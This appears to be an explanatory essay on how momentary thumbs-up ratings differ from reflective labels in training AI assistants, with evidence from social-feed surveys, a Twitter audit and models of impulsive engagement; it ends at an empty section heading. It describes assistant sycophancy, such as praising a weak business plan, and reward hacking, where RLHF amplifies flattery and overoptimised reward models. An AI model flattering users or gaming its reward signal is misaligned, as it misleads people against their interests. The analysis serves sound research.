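# Reflective Labels Versus Thumbs-Up Ratings for Training AI Assistants

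## Momentary ratings, stated preferences and reflective judgements

People's judgements of answers partly shape how AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude behave. A company collects these judgements as *labels* and uses them to train or evaluate the assistant. A label is a recorded judgement on an answer, or on another item such as a social-media post. The quickest labels come from users who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer. Slower ones come from people who have had time to think, facts to check or an outcome to look back on. The two kinds of label can differ for the same answer.

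A user might draft a plan for a meal-kit business and ask an assistant for an opinion. The plan is weak because it counts on customers staying for two years, while rival firms lose most of theirs within months. The assistant replies that the idea is exciting and the numbers look solid, and she presses thumbs-up. A month later she has signed a kitchen lease, few orders have come in, and she wishes the answer had mentioned customer retention. Her thumbs-up and her later judgement of the same answer conflict, which raises the question of which one developers should use to train the assistant.

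Most people would choose the founder's later verdict, and in this case they are probably right. OpenAI leaned the same way after it withdrew an over-agreeable update, promising in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) better measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". But the founder's two verdicts differ in several ways, and it helps to know which of those differences makes the later one better.

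Researchers call the assistant's failing here *sycophancy*, which means telling users what pleases them or matches their views at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Praising a good plan is not sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants with requests similar to the founder's. They asked for comments on maths solutions, arguments and poems, then repeated each request with an added sentence in which the user claimed to have written the text, or to like or dislike it. Comments on the same text were warmer when the user said they liked it or had written it, and harsher when the user said they disliked it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use a narrower definition that suits measurement. They count agreement with a false belief signalled in the user's message and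 exclude errors the model would have made anyway.

### What people do and what they say

Economists have two standard ways of finding out what someone wants. A *revealed preference* is what an observer infers from behaviour, an idea that *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) traces to Paul Samuelson in 1938. A *stated preference* is what a person says they want when asked.

Behaviour reflects confusion and inertia as well as preferences, even though it looks like stronger evidence than what people say. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) cites four companies that changed how employees joined the retirement plan. When employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% had done so six months after they started work. When the company enrolled everyone and let them opt out, 86% to 96% were members. The new form probably did not change what people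 wanted for their old age. The paper therefore distinguishes revealed preferences from a person's actual interests, and lists five things that make them differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and benefits and drawbacks that come at different times. At least three of these apply to a first-time founder reading feedback on a business plan. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises the same doubt about clicks, since a person may click on a link that neither benefits them nor reflects their values.

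Asking people to state their preferences doesn't solve the problem, though. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) warns that preferences stated in hypothetical or highly artificial settings may be especially inaccurate. In an experiment reported in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) found that people's choices conveyed their preferences to an AI better than prompts the same people had written. As few as two choices matched the predictive value of a prompt. Participants misjudged which method was more accurate and often picked the wrong one.

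A *thumbs rating* is the optional thumbs-up or thumbs-down that a user gives inside the product, usually just after an answer. It fits this scheme badly. It is a stated preference in form, because it answers a question such as "was this a good response?", but it can also be grouped with clicks and watch time as revealed preference. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a paper by academics and platform staff, does roughly that with the equivalents in social feeds. It classes likes, upvotes and downvotes as *engagement*, meaning an action that a user takes on an item. A thumbs rating differs from a survey answer mainly in its speed and in who gives it. According to the paper, surveys typically go to a random sample of users, while a small fraction of users often account for most of the engagement. Platforms have used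 the phrases "see more" and "see less" both as a survey question and as an optional control.

Behaviour can also be considered. OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and someone who still comes back after three months is acting on a good deal of experience, though they may be returning out of habit, a common problem with behavioural evidence.

Stated preferences shouldn't be equated with reflective ones. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, come close to equating them when they describe revealed preferences as the product of an automatic state and survey answers as the product of a more reflective one. Their participants each answered several questions about up to twenty tweets, and about any tweets that those quoted or replied to. The questions may well have prompted some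 thought, but they didn't give participants new facts or let them judge the tweets at a later time.

A *reflective label* is a judgement that someone makes with added time, evidence, guidance or knowledge of the outcome. The founder's verdict after a month is a reflective label, and it is also a *hindsight rating* because she has seen how things turned out. Any tool can collect reflective labels if people judge under these conditions, so in principle a thumbs button could do so if it appeared a month later.

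Paying someone for a label doesn't make it reflective either. A *rater* is a person paid to judge answers, usually under written guidelines. Sharma and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which crowd-workers see several responses to a prompt and mark the one they prefer. A worker who reads two replies to the meal-kit plan, picks the warmer one and moves on has put no more thought into the choice than the founder put into her thumbs-up, and perhaps less, since the worker's own money isn't at stake.

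### Four dimensions of a judgement

Judgements of the same answer can differ in when somebody makes them, what the judge knows, who the judge is and what question the judge answers. Any one of these can change while the others stay put. Here is how four possible labels on the meal-kit answer compare:

| Label | When | What the judge knows | Who judges | The question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | Seconds after the answer | The answer, and her own hopes | The user, if she feels like it | Was this good? |
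| Quick paid comparison | Right after reading two answers | The prompt and both answers | A stranger | Which is better? |
| Specialist's review | After a day of checking | How long rivals keep their customers | A paid expert | Is this advice sound? |
| Hindsight rating | A month later | How the business is doing | The user | Did this advice serve you? |

People can judge the same choice differently depending only on when they are asked. Beshears and colleagues give the example of an investment that lowers utility by 4 units when it is made and raises it by 6 one period later, for a person who gives half weight to everything in the future. If she is asked well in advance, she halves both amounts and wants to invest, since 3 − 2 = +1. If she is asked when the investment is due, the loss counts in full and she declines, since 3 − 4 = −1, although she has learned nothing new. If the loss is the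 discomfort of hearing that one's plan has a flaw, the same arithmetic describes somebody who sincerely asks for candour on Monday and gives it a thumbs-down on Tuesday. Considered judgements can therefore also be collected in advance, for example by asking the founder beforehand what sort of answer she wanted.

Nobody has a principled way to decide how long to wait before asking for a reflective judgement. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as a person's support for a whole course of events, judged by the preferences they hold at the end of it, and accepts that the verdict depends on where the end falls. A founder may be bitter after a month but glad after five years and a second, better company. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) argues that in new contexts people form their preferences while they reflect, so slow judgement may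 not uncover an existing preference. On that view, the founder's second verdict is partly a new opinion, influenced by whatever prompted her to reflect.

More time to think does not by itself give a person more knowledge. Beshears and colleagues cite surveys in which workers, on average, rated their own employer's stock as less risky than a diversified fund. Another week of thinking would do little to correct that belief, but a list of bankrupt employers might help more. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes the ideal as *informed preferences*, meaning what a person would want if they were rational and informed. Gabriel finds two difficulties with this ideal. First, nobody can observe such preferences, so a designer has to correct the observed ones with some filter and defend the choice of filter. Second, a perfectly informed person may still want things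 that harm themselves or others. He therefore distinguishes informed preferences from a person's interests, and both from moral values. The second difficulty applies fully to reflective labels.

Whether the person who wrote the prompt should also label the answers is "important and understudied", according to the newsletter Interconnects, which suggests that sycophancy may result when one person does both. Shapira and colleagues offer an untested conjecture about why this might happen. Raters tend to favour answers that match their own beliefs, and the author of a prompt shares any misconception it contains, while a separate rater often won't. Even if this is right, using a separate rater is only a partial remedy, because that rater may still prefer the reply that seems kinder to the user.

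The question put to raters also affects their judgements. A thumbs rating is an absolute judgement of a single answer, whereas a comparison is relative, and *Recognising the importance of preference change* cites research in which people judged the same object differently in the two formats. If both replies praise the meal-kit plan, a comparison records which praise reads better, but not the plan's lack of customers. The wording of the question can matter as much as the format. The same founder could, within a minute, give opposite answers to "Did you enjoy this reply?" and "Would you put your savings behind this reply?"

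### From labels to behaviour

Training requires far more judgements than people can supply, so developers build a stand-in. They fit a *reward model*, a model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, to the labels they have (some papers call it a preference model). With comparisons, the usual recipe is the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the difference between two scores to the chance that people prefer one answer to the other:

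$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Thumbs ratings apply to single answers rather than pairs, so the reward model can learn to predict how likely an answer is to get a thumbs-up. The assistant then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the assistant from drifting too far from where it started. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

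Training can turn a moderate preference for flattery among raters into almost constant flattery. Suppose raters choose a flattering reply over a candid one seven times in ten. The reward model then scores flattery higher by ln(7/3), about 0.85. Suppose also that before this training the assistant gives each reply half the time. The idealised version of training that Shapira and colleagues analyse multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{\beta r}$, where *r* is the score and *β* is the strength of the optimisation, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. At *β* = 1 the assistant flatters 70% of the time, the same rate at which raters chose flattery. At *β* = 2 the figure is 84%. At *β* = 4 it is 97%, and the assistant gives the candid reply only 3% of the time, although raters chose it 30% of the time.

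In this account, optimisation amplifies a bias already present in the reward scores, whether towards agreement or towards honesty. Shapira and colleagues tested this on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The endorsing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then drew several replies from a model and kept the one with the top score. Drawing more replies made agreement with the mistake more common on those prompts and rarer on the rest.

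### Goodhart's law

A reward model is an imperfect measure, and optimizing for it makes it less accurate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) quotes Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The simplest reason the gap between score and quality grows during training is selection. Suppose an answer's score equals its true quality plus a random error. The errors cancel out across all answers, but training favours the highest-scoring ones, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because it has a lucky error. If quality and error are independent, follow bell curves and vary by the same amount, then on average half of any gain in score is a gain in quality. When the score rises by 2, quality rises by 1, which leaves a gap of 1. When the score rises by 6, quality rises by 3 and the gap widens to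 3, even though the reward model is exactly as accurate as before.

Quality keeps rising in that simple model, but Gao and colleagues found that it can also fall. Since human labels are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of the human, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised answers against the small ones. As scored by the large reward model, the answers improved and then deteriorated. When they optimised by picking the best of *n* answers, the large reward model's score followed the curve *d*(*a* − *bd*), where *d* measures how far the answers have moved from the original assistant's and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the small reward model. The curve peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b* and then falls. The well-behaved random error that the simple model assumes can't produce a fall, so either the actual errors were less well-behaved or the small reward models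 were failing in some other way.

More labels help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how much a given number of comparisons can improve an assistant's true quality. The gain grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the logarithm of the number of comparisons and the distance that training may move the assistant. When the number of comparisons is the limit, increasing it from ten thousand to a hundred million doubles the logarithm but raises the gain by only about 41%. In that case, letting the assistant move further without adding comparisons doesn't increase the gain, and it risks the kind of decline that Gao and colleagues saw.

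Both sets of experiments, however, define the right answer as whatever the large model prefers, so they measure how far a reward model differs from the source of its labels. The founder's problem is in the labels themselves, because what she gives a thumbs-up can differ from what is in her interests. A hundred million more thumbs-ups would only make the reward model better at predicting thumbs-ups.

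## How social feeds came to predict survey answers as well as clicks

Video sites and social networks had this problem with clicks years before AI assistants had thumbs buttons. A feed ranks posts or videos by predicting what each user will do with them. From 2012 onwards YouTube, and later Facebook, added labels other than clicks. YouTube started with watch time, and both companies later used answers to short surveys about individual posts or videos.

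### YouTube moves from clicks to watch time

Until early 2012, YouTube chose which videos to suggest on the homepage and beside the player based on how many clicks they received. In March, YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) announced that time watched would now matter more, though clicks would still count. A click shows that the title and thumbnail attracted a viewer, but not that the viewer liked the video. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, posted that August, YouTube admitted that the old system had rewarded videos for attracting clicks. The new system favoured videos that increased viewing time over the whole visit, including time spent on the videos people watched next.

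When YouTube added watch time to its recommendations, views immediately fell by 20%, according to *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021). Cunningham and colleagues report that *retention*, users' tendency to keep coming back, rose in the long run.

Watch time is still a measure of engagement, so YouTube had replaced one kind of revealed preference with a more informative one. In 2012 the company argued that people who watch more must be happier with what they have found. By 2021 it was less sure, and its post described people staying up late watching random videos when they could have been learning a language. Critics inside and outside the company had already told Fortune (2019) that the focus on watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. Fortune also reported that YouTube used its main metrics to decide staff pay as well as to build its recommendation system.

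YouTube developed a measure it calls "valued watchtime". The company asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts the time they spent watching as valued only if they give it four or five. It also asks viewers who give very high or very low ratings to explain why. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a 2019 research paper described how YouTube predicted survey answers with a neural network and used the predictions in ranking.

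### Facebook asks whether a post was worth your time

Facebook had a similar problem with likes and comments. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 post in which Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that people engage more with content as it gets close to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it.

In 2019 Facebook began asking users "Is this post worth your time?". *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019) describes how the company's use of surveys spread. Facebook began using the answers to rank links in May, and photos and videos in August. Other surveys asked people to name their closest friends, or to say how much a particular Page or group mattered to them. In July 2020 the company added surveys about content people did not want, and combined the answers with records of posts that users had hidden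 or reported.

In spring 2021, Gupta announced a larger expansion in *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*. Facebook would ask which posts people found inspirational and whether they wanted more or fewer posts about subjects such as cooking, sport or politics. It would also look at posts that drew many angry reactions and ask people what they wanted to see less of. Gupta argued that surveys give a fuller picture of what people value because they mostly happen outside the immediate reaction to a post.

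That argument would make the survey answers something like reflective labels, but it fits later surveys poorly. In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues described a survey at Meta, Facebook's parent company, that appeared immediately after a video, while the viewer's emotional response was still fresh. They chose this timing to reduce errors of memory. The viewer states a preference, but with no more time or evidence than someone pressing a like button.

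### Turning a few answers into a prediction for everyone

Companies can't ask users about every item, so they ask about a few and predict the answers for the rest. They collect answers, train a model on them, add the model's predictions to the ranking, and test the result.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Meta surveys viewers of Reels, Facebook's short videos. Each day Meta randomly selects a proportion of viewing sessions and asks a single question, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", with a scale from 1 to 5. Some viewers don't reply, so Meta weights the answers to correct for differences between those who respond and those who don't.

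Companies differ in which items they ask about. Bakhshi and colleagues placed their question at random positions in the feed and included videos that users had skipped. At Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, according to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026). This rule gives viewers something to judge, but it leaves out videos they abandoned at once.

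Survey answers are scarce. Kuaishou shows its question on about 0.5% of video views, and users answer fewer than 2% of those questions. That gives less than one answer per ten thousand views, while every view produces a watch time.

Before training, the company usually reduces each answer to yes or no. Bakhshi and colleagues, who asked how likely people were to return for more posts like the one they had just seen, counted "likely" and "very likely" as yes and the two unlikely options as no. They threw out the neutral answers, because including them made the model worse at telling the other two groups apart. They then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the chance of a yes as

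$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

where *x* is a list of facts about the user and the item, *w* gives each fact a weight and *b* is a constant. It is the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model, and the survey model does much the same job in a feed as a reward model does for an assistant. One difference is that a feed selects from posts that already exist, whereas an assistant can learn to write new answers that score well.

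Much of *x* comes from engagement. Meta's Reels model takes the main ranking system's existing predictions of user actions as inputs, then adds information about the video and the user's behaviour and interests. A predicted survey answer is therefore based partly on the same clicks and watch times, and the surveys show which of them tend to go with a good rating.

YouTube checks its survey model by keeping some real answers out of training and comparing them with the model's predictions. Meta reports that its Reels model outperformed the hand-written rules it replaced. Of the videos that the old rules marked as matching a user's interests, 48.3% did match, according to the user. The new model raised this to 63.2%, so more than a third of the videos it marks as matches are still mistakes. The share of all matching videos that the system found rose from 45.4% to 66.1%.

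Cunningham and colleagues (2024) reported more evidence on accuracy from a daylong workshop with 18 participants from seven major platforms, universities and a research institute. Five of the seven platforms were already using item-level surveys. One said its predictions typically correlated with people's actual answers at about 0.2, though some of its models did better. Several platforms found that the same model worked better for some subjects or users than for others.

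A correlation of 0.2 means that the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in answers (0.2 squared). Predictions this weak are of little use for guessing what one person thinks of one post, but they can still help a feed choose from a large pool. If predictions and answers both follow bell curves, the tenth of posts with the highest predictions would get ratings about 0.35 standard deviations above average. Perfect predictions would raise this to 1.75, so the platform gets a fifth of the possible benefit. The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues avoided this loss because its participants rated the actual tweets.

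### The ranking formula

A *ranking formula* combines the predictions for an item into the score that decides its place in the feed. Cunningham and colleagues describe its core as typically a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = w_1p_1 + w_2p_2 + \dots + w_sp_s$$

Here $p_1$, $p_2$ and so on are the predicted chances that the user will take particular actions, such as liking the item or commenting on it. The last one, $p_s$, is the predicted chance of a favourable survey answer, and each *w* is the weight the company gives to a prediction. A real formula often has hundreds more terms and adjustments.

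Suppose that the founder of the meal-kit business opens her feed, where two posts compete for first place. One is a quarrel about whether founders should drop out of university, and the other is a former meal-kit owner's account of why her customers left. With invented numbers, the scores might look like this:

| | Weight | The quarrel | The owner's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
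| Chance of a comment | 5 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Chance of "worth my time" | 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| **Score without the survey term** | | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| **Score with the survey term** | | 0.80 | 0.82 |

The quarrel scores 0.28 higher on engagement because she is more likely to join in. The owner's account scores 0.30 higher on the survey prediction, so adding the survey term puts it narrowly first. This change in order requires a survey weight above 0.28/0.30, or about 0.93.

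A weak survey model makes such reversals harder. When a model distinguishes poorly between posts, its predictions stay close to the average. It might give the two posts 0.42 and 0.48 instead of 0.30 and 0.60. The lead shrinks to 0.06, and the survey weight would then have to exceed 0.28/0.06, or about 4.67, to change the order. The survey term's influence therefore depends on its weight and on how widely the predictions vary, not just on its inclusion in the formula.

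Companies can also use the prediction more cautiously. Bakhshi and colleagues changed an item's score only when the predicted chance of a yes was above 0.76 or below 0.38. Items above 0.76 got a fixed boost, and items below 0.38 lost more the lower their predicted chance was. The upper limit was strict enough that about 80% of boosts went to items users would have rated well. For demotions, the target was for 60% to be correct.

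### Surveys as the yardstick for other signals

A company can also use survey answers to decide how much each kind of engagement should count, so that surveys change the order of posts without appearing in the formula. Facebook described something close to this in January 2021, in *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* by Lada, Wang and Yan. The feed had to combine predictions that favoured different posts, such as a high chance of a like for one and a high chance of a comment for another. The company's stated goal was long-term value, which it measured by asking people whether a post was worth their time or an interaction was meaningful. It could then give more weight to the actions that went with favourable answers.

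In the founder's feed, surveys might show that people often comment on posts they consider a waste of time. If Facebook lowered the weight on comments from 5 to 0.3 and removed the survey term, the quarrel would score 0.124 and the owner's account 0.126. The owner's account would again rank first, even though the formula would use only likes and comments.

This use of surveys is attractive because the obvious alternative, choosing the weights that bring the most people back, is hard to carry out. According to Cunningham and colleagues, finding those weights takes many large, long experiments, so platforms can try only a few combinations. Past data are easier to get, but they mix the effect of the feed with differences between the people using it.

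The two uses overlap. If a survey model were a weighted sum of engagement predictions, $c_1p_1 + c_2p_2$, then adding it to the formula with weight $w_s$ would only change the engagement weights, from $w_1$ to $w_1 + w_sc_1$ and from $w_2$ to $w_2 + w_sc_2$. The survey model adds something new only if it has other information, such as the subject of a video, or combines the predictions in a more complicated way. Meta's Reels model has such information, so it can distinguish between two videos that would get the same likes and watch time.

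Researchers also use survey answers to judge a finished ranking. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) ranks short videos by predicted behaviour, then checks the ranking against questionnaire answers, which it treats as the best available approximation of real satisfaction. Cunningham and colleagues report two Facebook tests that show how this differs from putting predicted survey answers into the ranking formula. In 2020 Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to the formula for political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12% over 15 days. In the other test, described in a 2022 analysis, Facebook ranked posts partly by predicted dislike, using light negative signals such as clicks on the X that hides a post. "Worth your time" answers, used here to judge the ranking, rose by 3.3%.

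The dislike test suggests that even sparse behavioural data can be useful. People use negative reactions on Facebook only about 0.5% as often as positive ones, yet a model that used rare negative signals improved the survey results and reduced what Facebook called viral inflammatory content by 8–10%.

### What the tests can show

Before adopting a new ranking, a company gives it to a random group of users and compares them with others who keep the old one. Cunningham and colleagues say that companies usually run these tests for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch. For longer comparisons, typically over six to twelve months, a company keeps a *holdout group* of users who don't receive the new features.

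The length of an experiment matters because early results can reverse. Facebook once removed some quality measures from the ranking of a random group of users, mainly those that demoted clickbait and pages full of adverts. After a month these users were more active than others and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted trashy and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, then recovered within three months and overtook that of the holdout group. Both cases involved quality scores rather than surveys, but there is no obvious reason why the effects of a survey term could not reverse too.

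The published tests of survey models are mostly short. Meta ran its Reels test on more than 10 million users, Bakhshi and colleagues ran theirs for 14 days, and Li and colleagues ran theirs for seven days in two parts of the Kuaishou service. The main results were:

| System | Survey answers | Use of the service | Unwanted content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook Reels, interest question | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84% | Total engagement +5.2% | Rule violations −0.34% |
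| Meta video feed, likelihood of return | – | Sessions per user +0.03% | Reported content −1.36% |
| Kuaishou, satisfaction question | "Satisfied" +0.93% and +0.53% | Watch time +0.56% and +0.46% | – |

The first column of results is the least surprising, since a system trained to find videos that people rate highly should get higher ratings. As in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, where small reward models learned to imitate a large one, this shows that the system can predict the label more than it shows that the label was worth predicting. The fall in reported content is better evidence of the label's worth because nobody trained the survey model to predict reports. *USM* (2024), which describes a survey model designed to limit bad experiences, found similar effects after launch, with reports down by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%.

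Better ratings for individual items don't seem to make people much more satisfied overall. Platforms at the workshop agreed that most ranking changes affect people's general satisfaction with a service too little to measure reliably. Even large changes typically shift broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. The effects may be real but too small to detect, or a slightly better selection of videos may not make much difference to people's lives.

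There is even less evidence on retention. Several platforms at the workshop said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, though others did not, and the result depended on how they worded the question and measured retention. In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this.

Bakhshi and colleagues tested whether survey answers help predict if a user will come back the next day. Their baseline model used the user's past activity and was right 78.0% of the time. Adding answers to an older question, "Was this video worth your time?", left accuracy at 78.0%, and adding answers to the older question about interest raised it to 78.2%, which was not a statistically significant change. Adding answers to their own question, about how likely the user was to return for similar posts, raised it to 83.0%. When they used predicted answers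 to that question in ranking, sessions per user rose by 0.03% (± 0.026%). They acknowledge that this doesn't establish any longer-term value to users.

It makes sense that asking people whether they will return best predicts whether they do. But that question is less suited to finding out what they value. Someone who wants to give up late-night videos can truthfully answer that she is very likely to come back, and a feed that acts on her answer will reinforce the habit she wants to break.

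Meta reports that its Reels model, which relies on the interest question, improved retention, but it gives no figure. This is compatible with that question's poor results in the prediction exercise. One answer about one video may be almost useless for predicting whether a person returns tomorrow, but a feed that uses such answers to help select every video could still change how often they return.

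### Surveys beside engagement

None of these companies replaced engagement with surveys. Gupta said in the 2021 announcement that engagement would remain one of many signals, and the current descriptions still include it. Meta publishes a list of the predictions it uses most often for posts from a Facebook user's friends, Pages and groups, and sorts them into three tiers by usefulness. The chance that a user will find a post worth their time is in the middle tier, along with the chances of a like and a comment. The top tier is mostly engagement, such as clicking, sharing and watching.

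Meta's more recent documents make it hard to judge how much influence surveys have. In January 2026 the company said that predicted interest was one of the inputs to the Reels ranking, giving a modest boost to some videos and demoting others. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, lists ten of the significant predictions behind Reels, all of them about user actions such as watching to the end or hiding a reel. The list doesn't mention surveys, but it is only a selection, so the survey model may well still be in use.

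YouTube gives satisfaction more prominence. Its help page, *YouTube's Recommendation System*, lists long-term viewer satisfaction as one of the algorithm's two goals, but survey responses are just one of many signals it lists, along with watching, likes, shares and comments. In 2025 Search Engine Journal quoted Beaupré, a YouTube director, as saying that the company wants to understand how viewers "feel about the time they're spending" as well as what they do. There is no single set of weights to inspect, because, as Beaupré explains in PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*, the weights vary between people, between devices and over time for the same person. Time spent may count for more on a television, and a like for more on a phone, where the button is easier to press.

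The companies have a strong commercial reason to keep engagement in the formula. In 2020 Facebook and Instagram gave some users a nearly chronological feed, and over three months these users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the ranking formulas for the ordinary feeds in such comparisons also include many other terms, so engagement predictions may not explain the whole difference. Still, the difference is far larger than any change in use in the survey tests.

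YouTube doesn't rely on satisfaction alone either. In its 2021 post, the company acknowledges that someone may be very satisfied with videos claiming the Earth is flat, but says it doesn't want to recommend them. For news and information, it pays evaluators to assess videos and channels under published guidelines, with help from experts such as doctors on medical subjects. YouTube trains a model on their judgements to apply them across the site, where they can override clicks, watch time and survey answers.

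## What ranking by stated preference changes in a feed

The companies described above mix predicted survey answers with engagement, so their tests can't show what a feed based only on stated preferences would look like. In 2023 Milli and colleagues built such a feed on a small scale. They asked Twitter users about the tweets at the top of their own timelines, then re-ranked those tweets by the answers. The new ranking contained less anger than Twitter's but leaned further towards each reader's own political side.

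### The Twitter audit

Twitter offered two timelines at the time. One ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as the chance that a user would retweet, reply or linger for at least two minutes. The other listed recent tweets from the accounts a user followed, newest first. Comparing the two helps separate the effect of ranking from the effect of who people choose to follow.

Between 11 and 27 February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American users through an online panel. Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets of their engagement timeline and temporarily hid the page. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts the person followed. They left out adverts and showed both sets together in random order. On average, 2.35 tweets appeared in both sets, so a typical participant judged about eighteen different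 tweets.

For each tweet, participants rated how angry, anxious, happy or sad the author seemed, and how the tweet made them feel. If a tweet was political, they also rated how far left or right it was, whether it attacked the opposing side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about each side. They gave their stated preference for every tweet by answering yes, no or indifferent when asked if they wanted to see tweets like it.

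Tweets in the engagement timeline expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than those in the chronological timeline, where one standard deviation is the typical spread between users' chronological timelines. Attacks on the other political side were 0.24 standard deviations more common, appearing in about 11.6% of tweets, compared with 8.5% in the chronological timeline. Readers on both the left and the right felt worse about their political opponents after reading the engagement timeline.

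Readers reported feeling a little happier with the engagement timeline, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected it to leave people happier and less angry, since platforms test their rankings for whether users come back.

People wanted the engagement timeline's tweets only slightly more than the chronological timeline's, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the service with the engagement timeline.

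Milli and colleagues registered these comparisons before they collected the data, which makes it less likely that they chose the striking results afterwards. To check whether readers had misjudged the tweets, they also asked the language model GPT-4 the questions about content. Its answers were much the same, except that it rated the political tweets in the engagement timeline as even angrier than readers had.

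### Why more engagement can mean less value

People can spend more time on a feed they hardly prefer. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be right.

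The model gives each user an impulsive self and a deliberate self, and treats the deliberate self's preferences as what the user really wants. After each item, the impulsive self has a probability *p* of continuing to the next one without thinking. Otherwise, the deliberate self decides whether to stay. The deliberate self gets an average value *v* from each item while it is interested, and remains interested after each item with probability *q*. For each item, the user also gives up *W*, the value of whatever else they could have been doing.

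A visit then has two phases. In the first, which lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, the user is still interested and gains *v* − *W* from each item. In the second she has had enough, but the impulsive self keeps her there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items, each of which costs her *W*. Adding the phases together gives

$$\text{value of a visit} = \frac{v - W}{1 - q} - \frac{pW}{1 - p}$$

$$\text{length of a visit} = \frac{1}{1 - q} + \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

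If the value would be negative, the deliberate self doesn't open the app at all.

Suppose the founder of the meal-kit business reads a feed in the evenings, with *v* = 1.5, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9. Here is what happens as the platform picks more absorbing posts and nothing else changes:

| Chance that impulse carries her on (*p*) | Items per visit | Value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
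| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

The platform can see how many items the user consumes but not their value to her. Its figures improve steadily until she suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only *p* varies, the content that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero value.

The platform could also have reached fifteen items by holding her interest for longer. If *p* is 0 and *q* rises to 14/15, she again views fifteen items, but the visit is worth 7.5 to her. Even a platform that cares only about her welfare can't use the length of a visit to tell this case from the one in which she gains nothing.

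Absorbing content is not always bad, either. Suppose more absorbing posts are also better, so that *v* = 1.5 + 0.4*p*. As *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, the value of a visit rises from 5 to 6, and engagement rises too. Beyond 0.5, engagement keeps growing but value falls, reaching zero when *p* is about 0.9 and she is viewing nearly nineteen items.

Something similar may explain the two ratings in the Twitter audit. Political tweets could be like the chips, with engagement favouring angry ones that people want less, while on other subjects engagement is a better guide to what people want. This is only a guess, because the audit didn't measure how impulsively people use Twitter.

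The model also suggests a weakness in surveys about single items. In the second phase of a visit, the posts may be as good as they were earlier, but the founder has seen enough of them. If she rated them the next morning, she might truthfully ask for more of the same. It would be better to ask whether she wanted to keep scrolling.

The model generously assumes that a user's deliberate self can accurately estimate what a visit will be worth before opening the app. Someone who underestimates how long she will stay could keep coming back even though the visits leave her worse off, and the platform would never see the sudden exit that might have warned it.

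### A calmer feed that leans towards the reader's side

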